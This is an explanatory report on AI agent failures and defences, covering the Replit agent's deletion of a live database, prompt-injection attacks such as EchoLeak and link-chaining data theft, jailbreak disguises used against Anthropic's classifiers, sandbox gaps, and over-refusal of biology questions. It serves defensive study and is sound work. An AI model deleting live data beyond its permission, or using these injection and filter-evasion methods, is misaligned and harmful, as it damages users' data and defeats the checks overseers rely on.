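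Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and said it was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. Separating the databases is the more important change because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Most of the public evidence comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots, but Masad confirmed the deletion, and his admission is more credible because it was embarrassing for Replit.

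### Waymo's stalled cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected around 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that they have interpreted the situation correctly. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

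This can happen suddenly. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, who each need 30 seconds to deal with a request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. In a power cut, each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. If no car had to queue, the cars would make about 76 requests a minute, almost twice what the workers can answer.

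The queue grows until requests arrive no faster than the remote workers answer them, because a waiting car can't make another request. With 40 answers a minute for 800 cars, each car gets one every 20 minutes. It drives for ten of those minutes and is stopped for the other ten, so half the fleet is stopped at any moment. This could happen even if every car is working as designed and the remote workers are answering as fast as ever.

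Waymo's account fits what people in the city saw and filmed, but it leaves out how many cars got stuck, which is the most useful number. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, which is good evidence that they could usually do it. Without a count of the stuck cars, though, nobody can calculate how often they failed. If another 70 attempts ended in a long stop, the failure rate was about 1%, and if another 700 did, it was about 9%. Only Waymo has the logs that would show this count, how long cars waited, and whether the backlog accounts for all of the stoppages.

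Waymo had anticipated that a single car might need help at a junction where the traffic lights were out, but it hadn't prepared well enough for hundreds of cars needing help for the same reason. Stopping is a sensible fallback for one car, but streets need to stay clear in an emergency, and a stopped car can block an ambulance. Waymo recovered within a day, after it instructed its cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in groups.

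Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks, so the safety of the change depends on how often those checks caught mistakes. The company also promised to improve its emergency plans.

Any organisation that uses people as a backup for AI could have the same problem. The hospital's assistant might pass 20 unclear messages a day to a clerk without trouble. If the booking system failed and the assistant passed on 600, the clerk would fall behind just when patients most needed an answer. The hospital should plan its staffing for such surges and decide in advance which messages can wait.

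### What incident reports can and can't show

A good incident report traces the chain of causes behind a failure. It proves that the failure is possible, as a successful laboratory attack does, and it can also reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for. For example, few benchmarks for self-driving cars would have included the length of the queue for remote help.

Blocking any one of several steps in the Binance theft might have stopped the attackers, so experts on interviews, laptops and AI can each point to a different cause and be partly right. The report can't establish which precaution would prevent the most thefts in future, because that would require many cases, including attacks that failed.

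Early reports can also be wrong. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, suggested that one engineer's laptop was the source and put the frozen assets at about $3 billion. Binance later found further points of entry and lowered the figure to $2.85 billion. Its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had used a self-destruct mechanism to erase their tools and traces, which made the investigation harder. The company that suffers an incident usually has the best evidence, but it has reasons to stress how sophisticated the attackers were.

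Incident reports can't provide a rate, because a rate needs a reliable count of failures and a count of the occasions on which a failure could have happened. Even the number of failures is uncertain. If N incidents occur, somebody notices each with probability d, and a noticed incident becomes public with probability p, the expected number of public incidents is

N × d × p.

Suppose ten incidents with email assistants become public in a year. If people notice half of all incidents and publish half of those, there were about 40. If they notice a tenth and publish a tenth of those, there were about 1,000. The public record would look the same either way. A company that improved its monitoring could also appear less safe because it noticed more incidents.

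Binance said it had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026 before the theft succeeded. This count is similarly incomplete because it includes only the attempts that Binance noticed. Those attempts may also have ranged from a crude email to a serious intrusion, so the success rate can't be taken as one in 58.

People who cause an incident may also have reasons to hide it. An employee who runs malware during a job interview, Segal notes, can't report it without admitting to looking for another job. Segal had no evidence that this happened at Binance, but suggests that companies should promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward. Companies have a similar reason to hide an incident when reporting it might lose them customers.

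The five cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how common such failures are. The Binance theft was impossible to hide because anyone can watch transfers on a public blockchain and customers couldn't withdraw their money. Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street. Lemkin was describing the Replit project to a large online audience as it happened. Aim Security and Manifold Security searched for flaws and had a commercial reason to publish what they found. Journalists then favoured the cases that were large, new or easy to picture. If a hospital's AI assistant sent a few patients' records to a stranger without anyone noticing, none of these reasons might apply.

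## Designs that limit what a hijacked system can do

After its agent deleted a live database, Replit separated that database from the development one so that the agent's mistakes could no longer affect the live one. Security engineers can treat attacks the same way, by assuming that someone will eventually hijack the model and using ordinary software to limit the harm. This software blocks certain actions whatever text the model produces, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack, and clever wording alone doesn't get an attacker past it.

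Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

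### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. The hospital's assistant has this "lethal trifecta" because it looks up patients' details, opens mail from strangers and writes replies.

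Removing any one of these three abilities prevents the theft. An assistant with no access to records has nothing to leak, and one that reads only trusted text gives outsiders no way to insert instructions. A hijacked assistant that cannot send data out could collect the records but not deliver them. The ability to send data out is easy to overlook. EchoLeak sent data through the web address of an image, and a link that the user clicks can also carry data.

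Willison listed 17 such attacks on products between April 2023 and June 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the attack used to send data out. But users who connect several tools to one agent can recreate the combination themselves, and no single vendor can prevent that. He distrusts products advertised as detecting 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying.

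Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them. Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because "change state" covers deleting a file or making a payment as well as leaking data.

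The hospital could follow the rule in three ways. The assistant could read mail only from known colleagues, which gives up A. It could answer strangers' questions about opening hours without access to any records, which gives up B. Or it could read everything and draft replies for a clerk to send, which gives up C. Meta also lets an agent change which one it gives up during a session. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

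Following the rule doesn't make an agent safe. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, calls both ideas "helpful heuristics" and says researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the properties. An assistant with no access to records could still send strangers false information in the hospital's name. Meta acknowledges that the rule targets only the most serious consequences of injection and doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. For example, the Replit agent could have followed the rule by reading only trusted text and still deleted the database.

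### One request through CaMeL

The Rule of Two treats a session as a whole, so one stranger's email can restrict everything the agent does afterwards. CaMeL, a design from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), tracks each piece of data instead. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split the agent into a privileged model, which plans the work but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but can't use tools.

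Suppose a clerk at the hospital writes, "Send Dr Shah the document she asked for in this morning's email." The privileged model sees only this sentence and a description of the tools. It writes a short program:

1. Find this morning's email from Dr Shah.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the name of the document.
3. Fetch the document with that name.
4. Send it to Dr Shah's address in the staff directory.

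An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. The document's name is labelled untrusted because it came from an email, while the document keeps its own list of permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the hospital's policies. In this case, it sends the document if Dr Shah is on the list.

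Suppose the email quotes an outsider's message that contains a hidden request to forward ten patients' test results to another address. The request may hijack the quarantined model, but that model can only return a value for "the name of the document". The program has no step that sends anything to another address, and the privileged model never receives the request.

The attacker can still change the value. If the quarantined model returns the name of the payroll file, the interpreter fetches that file instead. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of the design, explains that this is why separating the models isn't enough. The labels provide the second barrier. They don't list Dr Shah as a permitted reader of the payroll file, so the interpreter refuses to send it or asks the clerk.

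CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, the simulated office. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL read and wrote nearly three times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, which roughly triples the cost of using the model.

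CaMeL reduced usefulness much more with the older GPT-4o. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared CaMeL's published result with that of their own unprotected agent. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 54% of tasks and the unprotected agent 83%. When every task came with an attack, CaMeL completed 55% and the unprotected agent 50%. The results without attacks matter more to the hospital, since most of its mail is harmless.

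CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it than its perfect score against these attacks. An attacker who completely controls the quarantined model still can't give the agent a new instruction. The score alone isn't strong evidence, because the Sanitizer also had a perfect score on AgentDojo until its attacker adapted.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that only the privileged model's program determines which tool calls can run, in what order and under what conditions, a property called control flow integrity. This guarantee depends on the user's request being genuine and the interpreter working correctly. The labels add a second guarantee, that no tool call breaks a policy, but its strength depends on the quality of the policies and labels.

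Neither guarantee ensures that the text is true. If someone sends an email falsely claiming that a clinic has moved, the assistant may put the false address in a summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send the day's schedule to his boss. Text planted in the calendar can change the contents of the message, though not its recipient. CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such attacks from its aims.

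A badly written policy can also undo the protection. If the hospital let any staff member receive any internal file, the interpreter would send Dr Shah the payroll. Labels can be wrong too. CaMeL treats everything the user types as trusted, so if a clerk pastes a stranger's message into a request, that message is treated as if the clerk had written it. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed fully specified how to assign labels in practice.

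Information can also leak without anyone sending it. If a program opens a particular web page only when a patient's record mentions diabetes, the owner of the page can learn the diagnosis from the visit alone. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind, known as side channels, in their own system.

An agent that remembers earlier requests creates another difficulty, because a note it saved from a hostile email on Monday could influence a different task on Friday. *SPA* (2026) extends the approach to such agents by keeping the labels on saved data and hiding its contents from the planner.

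### Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads anything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that instead chooses its steps one at a time. Both use information-flow control, an older security technique that tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go.

FIDES combines labels by simple rules. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Anything made from two private sources is readable only by people who may read both. If Shah, Patel and the clerk may read a letter, and Patel, the clerk and the laboratory may read a test result, only Patel and the clerk may read a summary of the two. FIDES then applies two main policies:

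- An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it.
- An agent may send data with permitted readers S to recipients R only if R ⊆ S, meaning that every recipient is a permitted reader.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it under a name such as "email 1" and shows the planner only the name. The planner can pass the email to another tool without reading it. If the next step depends on whether the email contains a meeting request, a quarantined model can read the email but answer only yes or no. A hostile email could still cause the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction to the planner.

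The team tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces. The table shows successful injections after the researchers removed cases that AgentDojo had scored incorrectly. It also shows the simple average of the four workplaces' completion rates without attacks.

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
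| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped every attack even for an ordinary agent, but they halved the number of tasks it completed. Hiding untrusted data recovered only some of that loss. Many of the banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

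These figures depend on labels made with knowledge of the attacks. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. A hospital has no list of the attacks it will face, so it would have to label more data as untrusted, which would block more tasks, or risk missing the data an attacker targets.

### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

A hospital may not need anything as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, which the table applies to the hospital.

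| Pattern | At the hospital | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before it reads any mail | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each letter and returns only "urgent" or "routine" | Get the attacker's own letter misfiled |
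| Dual model | A planner directs a quarantined model but never sees the text it reads | Corrupt a value that the planner passes on |
| Code, then execute | A model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Context minimisation | The system turns a request into a database search, then deletes the request before replying | Influence the search |

Map-reduce would suit the hospital's sorting job well. Someone could write a hostile letter that the AI marks as urgent, but it couldn't affect how the AI sorts any other letter. The sender could achieve nearly the same result by lying about the symptoms, so the AI would add little danger.

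### Sandboxes and minimal permissions

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can reach from its blast radius, the harm it could still do after every control has worked. A hospital assistant that drafts replies for a clerk to approve can't send a record by email. But it has read the record and could leak it by another route, so the hospital should limit what the assistant reads as well as what it sends.

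Minimal permissions mean giving an agent only the access its current task requires. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that work for one task and one system. If the hospital's assistant could open only the record of the patient it was answering, a hijacker might get one record instead of all of them. OpenAI also says that permission to use a tool isn't permission to do everything the tool can do. In its guide's example, an agent that handles invoices finds that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount are acceptable, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract.

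A sandbox is a closed environment that limits the files, programs and network addresses an agent can use. A developer might let an agent contact only websites on an approved list, but such lists can have gaps. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a list for Anthropic's Claude Cowork that included Anthropic's own file service, where an attacker with an account could collect stolen files. The default list for Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site that records whatever anyone sends to it. Fogel described cases in which an agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox, so developers should keep the sandbox settings where the agent can't edit them.

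Progent checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment on part of the benchmark with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then targeted the language model that writes Progent's permissions by disguising the harmful action as a necessary step. This adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

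That is encouraging, because adaptive attacks usually made other defences look much worse. But the researchers admit that their disguise may have been a weak attack, since it also made the agent less likely to obey. Progent also reduced completed tasks from 45% to 27% under the standard attack, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. If each call took two seconds, a task that needed five calls without Progent would take two and a half minutes with it, instead of ten seconds.

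Narisetty and colleagues also point out that nobody has independently tested this class of designs against adaptive attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did with twelve other defences. An attacker might cause harm using only actions the policy permits, and their experiment didn't test that.

### How well people check an agent's actions

Most of these designs rely on a person to decide when the software can't, but people get used to clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

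Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. At one point, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI model used as an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

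The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a hospital clerk would, so the true rate may be higher. Anthropic was also explaining why it had made the automated check the default. But the fall from 17% to 5% fits other researchers' long-standing warnings about tired reviewers.

Using both checks would have stopped 89.6% instead of the automated check's 89.0%, because people refused only six of the commands it allowed. The hospital would do better to ask for approval rarely and show the clerk something substantial when it does. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of the individual requests. A clerk is similarly more likely to notice a problem in a finished letter, with its recipient and attachments, than in the twentieth request to open a file.

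Anthropic's automated check can also fail, because it relies on a model's judgement. The company hired Trajectory Labs to test it against prompt injections, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But only about two of 2,160 attempts (0.09%) succeeded even without the check or other added safeguards, so the test could barely measure how much the check helped. The attacks were also designed for an older model. Within weeks, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past the check about 80% of the time.

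OpenAI advises against relying only on a model's judgement to prevent an action that must never happen automatically. A model can recommend that the hospital's assistant not release a record, but the hospital needs a rule in the records system to guarantee that the assistant won't.

### Limits in products

Several companies added firm limits to their products in 2026. In June, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT users, including those with free accounts. It restricts network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. OpenAI says the mode doesn't stop prompt injections from appearing in cached web pages or uploaded files, and these can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong. Willison approved of the design because the limits don't depend on an AI model's judgement. He also inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably prevent data theft. OpenAI's security chief,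 Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

Google uses similar limits for Gemini in Workspace, its email and office software. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine with rules that require the user's confirmation, clean up web addresses and restrict how the agent can combine tools. Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model, and it uses them alongside trained detectors. It says that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rates, so a buyer can't tell how much protection the rules provide.

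Anthropic restricted which web addresses Claude's chat assistant could open. It could open addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but not a new address into which an attacker had told it to put private data. It could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July, Willison reported that the researcher Ayush Paul had used a series of these links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the assistant from following such links.

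A permission that looks harmless can still let data leak. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened one, the images in it could send data to an outsider, much as in EchoLeak.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Designs such as CaMeL work best when the agent can plan from the user's request alone. Only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require the agent to make a new plan along the way. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks that all require this. For example, an agent making a purchase might find that it has to log in and fetch a code from an email. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring all third-party instructions. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

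| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 28% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison, so it was perfectly secure only because it did no useful work. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a compromise that starts with a plan but allows some changes during the task. This design kept more than half of GPT-4o's usefulness, though some of the researchers who built it also built AgentDyn.

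CaMeL's zero doesn't show that it is useless, because every task was of a kind it can't plan for, and nobody knows how common such tasks are in a real office. Li and colleagues also told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, but CaMeL relies on the user's approval in unclear cases. The attacks didn't adapt to the defences, which makes defences inside the model look stronger than they are. MetaSecAlign had one of the best results, with 55% of tasks completed and 9% of attacks successful, but it had already failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack.

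Browsing is even harder to plan, because an agent normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program in advance that covers many possible screens. It might include one branch for a page with a cookie notice and another for a page without one. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

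An attacker still can't add a new action to such a program, but can trick the agent into taking the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues showed this with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice and led to a malicious site. Labels help little here. A policy can easily restrict "send email", but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

### Whether strict limits make agents useless

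People buy agents to handle work that they haven't planned in detail. An agent that can't react to what it reads may have little advantage over an ordinary program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) calls the fixed division into two models a rigid design choice. OpenAI also warns that strict controls may push users towards tools with less oversight if they make legitimate work difficult. Some Claude Code users already avoid such controls. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

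Better models can reduce the loss of usefulness from these designs, but only on tasks whose steps are predictable, because even a better model can't plan for information it isn't allowed to see. CaMeL lost about 29 percentage points of usefulness with GPT-4o but only seven with o3. FIDES with policy checks completed eight percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1.

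Willison's more practical reply is that developers should usually remove the agent's ability to send data out, because this reduces its usefulness the least. The hospital's assistant could still read every email and look up every record, but send replies only to the address already in the patient's file. A hijacker could still make it send a patient the wrong letter, which would be serious if the letter contained someone else's results. The records system could prevent that leak by giving the assistant access to only one patient's file at a time.

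The hardest tasks to secure are those in which a stranger's text is supposed to cause an action. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email and, if it asks for a meeting, adds one to the calendar. They say the deepest open problem in the field is the lack of a general account of which such tasks can be made secure. Until there is one, the hospital can decide by how much harm a mistake would do. A clerk can delete a false appointment in a minute, so the assistant could add appointments without asking. It shouldn't release test results because of an email, however convincing.

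## Detection, fallback and recovery

Strict permissions limit what a hijacked assistant can do, but it could still send a patient the wrong letter or fill a clinic with false appointments. The hospital needs a way to notice this, undo it and keep answering patients in the meantime.

### Filters around the model

Anthropic runs filters called constitutional classifiers around its Claude models to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each is a smaller AI model that estimates whether a conversation is harmful. Its training examples come from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making a banned chemical.

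According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests. Outsiders offered rewards for breaking it found one universal jailbreak.

That version used one filter for the user's message and another for the model's answer, and attackers exploited the separation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful question through a long piece of computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model use code words, so that its answer looked harmless to a filter that checked only the answer. These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one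 disguise and to 32% under another. The wide gap between those two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

The team therefore built a single filter that reads the answer together with the question. This worked better but took 50% more computation, so they added a smaller check that runs first. In the final system, this check is a linear probe, which takes numbers the model has already computed while writing, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 20,000 times as many. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights.

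The table compares the older design with its three successors. A jailbreak counted as "serious" if it got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions about weapons in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
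| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the evidence that the final design is the most robust is much weaker because it rests on a count of one jailbreak. If the final design were exactly as vulnerable as the second, testers would find an average of 1.75 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none almost half the time.

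Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the original study. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Compared with that rate, the fall was about a third.

No tester in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions under either of the last two designs. But experts outside the programme did find some for the third design, with considerable effort and automated tools. The lack of such jailbreaks for the final design may therefore be partly due to who tested it.

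### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but flags 0.1% of harmless messages. Ten million messages would include 100 attacks. The detector would catch 95 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, or about 105 for each attack it caught.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

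pd / (pd + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of messages that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless messages it flags. A vendor that tested this detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages could truthfully report that 99.9% of its alarms were real. At the hospital, fewer than 1% would be.

If the hospital received 1,000 emails a day, its staff would see about one false alarm a day and one attack every 100 days. A clerk who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row will probably dismiss the next alarm too. To make half the alarms real, the vendor would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold without missing more attacks.

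The same arithmetic applies to Claude's filters, which refused 50 requests in 100,000. If one request in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with such weapons, at most one in 50 of the refused requests could be a real attempt. The true share of attacks in Claude's traffic isn't public, so the one in 100,000 is only an illustration.

Another remedy is to make false alarms less disruptive. When a filter flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a weaker model answers it and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. A slightly worse answer is much easier to tolerate than a refusal, so the company could set the filters to flag requests on weaker evidence.

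Anthropic set the filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more disguised attacks but inconveniences more people. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026, the company rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter, which cut biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Hospital staff can now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, but a question about toxicology still goes to the weaker model. Anthropic widened the margin again for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at cyberattacks, though the company says there are still fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch.

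### Watching an account over time

A filter that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread across many. For its most capable models, Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. It says it logs all human access to the data, doesn't train models on it, and deletes it after that period in almost all cases. A hospital would still have to decide whether it can let a supplier hold patients' details for that long.

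Records like these can make weak alarms more useful. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, and a typical user sends 1,000 a month. If false alarms were independent, only about one user in 6,000 would trigger five or more in a month. Someone trying hundreds of jailbreaks would trigger five alarms within minutes. The provider could then review, restrict or close the account.

But false alarms aren't independent, so a toxicologist who asks about poisons every day would soon pass the limit. Someone should therefore review an account before closing it. An attacker can also spread attempts across many accounts. Closing an account makes even less sense after an indirect prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. If a stranger's email hijacked the hospital's assistant, suspending the hospital's account would stop the leak but also cut off its patients.

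### Why layers don't multiply

Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent. If instead 8% of attacks use a disguise that none of the filters can detect, and each filter misses about 2% of the rest, each still misses about 10% on its own. Together, however, they miss 8%, which is 80 times as many. An attacker who discovers the disguise will then use it in every attack.

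Filters that work in different ways share fewer blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the system. The two classifiers' scores were more alike than those of the probe and the larger classifier, even though all three had similar training data. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the best weighting using the same exchanges they tested it on, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. A hospital adding a second filter should therefore look for one that works differently, not just one from a different vendor.

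Products from different vendors may run on the same model and so fail together. Pan and colleagues recommend independent checks and "circuit breakers", which automatically cut off part of a network before a failure spreads.

Services that share a model can also lose it at the same time. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July. A hospital whose main and backup assistants both ran on Fable 5 would have lost both for 19 days, without any attack or technical fault.

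### Retraining after a new attack

Since no filter stops everything, developers also try to learn quickly from the attacks that get through. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on six kinds of jailbreak. They took one successful example of each kind and had a language model write 1,000 imitations. They then retrained a filter on the imitations and on harmless messages, and tested it on new attacks.

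The retrained filter reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% on average, and of altered versions, such as translated, misspelled or differently encoded ones, by 93.6%. Simple text-matching rules also worked well on attacks of the same kinds, but much less well on altered ones. Generating more imitations helped a lot, while using a more capable model to write them usually helped only a little.

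These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker was adapting to the new filter. The models are also old. The method depends on someone recognising a successful jailbreak afterwards. An AI judge did this in the experiment, but in practice an attack that nobody notices can't become a training example.

Some newer filters find their own training examples. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) retrains when it receives messages unlike those it has seen before. It usually reached its best performance against a new kind of attack after two rounds of updates, but some kinds took up to 38. Requests in Zulu or in Base64, a way of encoding text, were among the harder ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that looking for unfamiliar messages can miss harmful ones that seem ordinary, such as a hostile email written like a normal referral.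 It proposes searching real traffic for the filter's mistakes instead and having people confirm a small number of them.

Fable 5's suspension led to rapid retraining. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and had it identify software flaws, in one case with code that exploited the flaw. By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked this technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also flagged more harmless programming requests.

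The 99% figure covers the reported technique, but not variations an attacker might try next. The flaw was also less serious than the response to it suggests, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious such a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4, based on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw would have scored high in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score 0 today. A scale like this could help a developer decide whether to switch a model off or repair it while it runs.

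### Undoing the damage

Retraining a filter doesn't reverse what an attacker has already done. The hospital should first cut off the assistant's access and change its credentials, because an intruder who still has a working password can undo any repair. It should also change every password the assistant could have read, including any that staff emailed. Binance replaced one engineer's computer and credentials after the first intrusion, but the attackers returned through a colleague.

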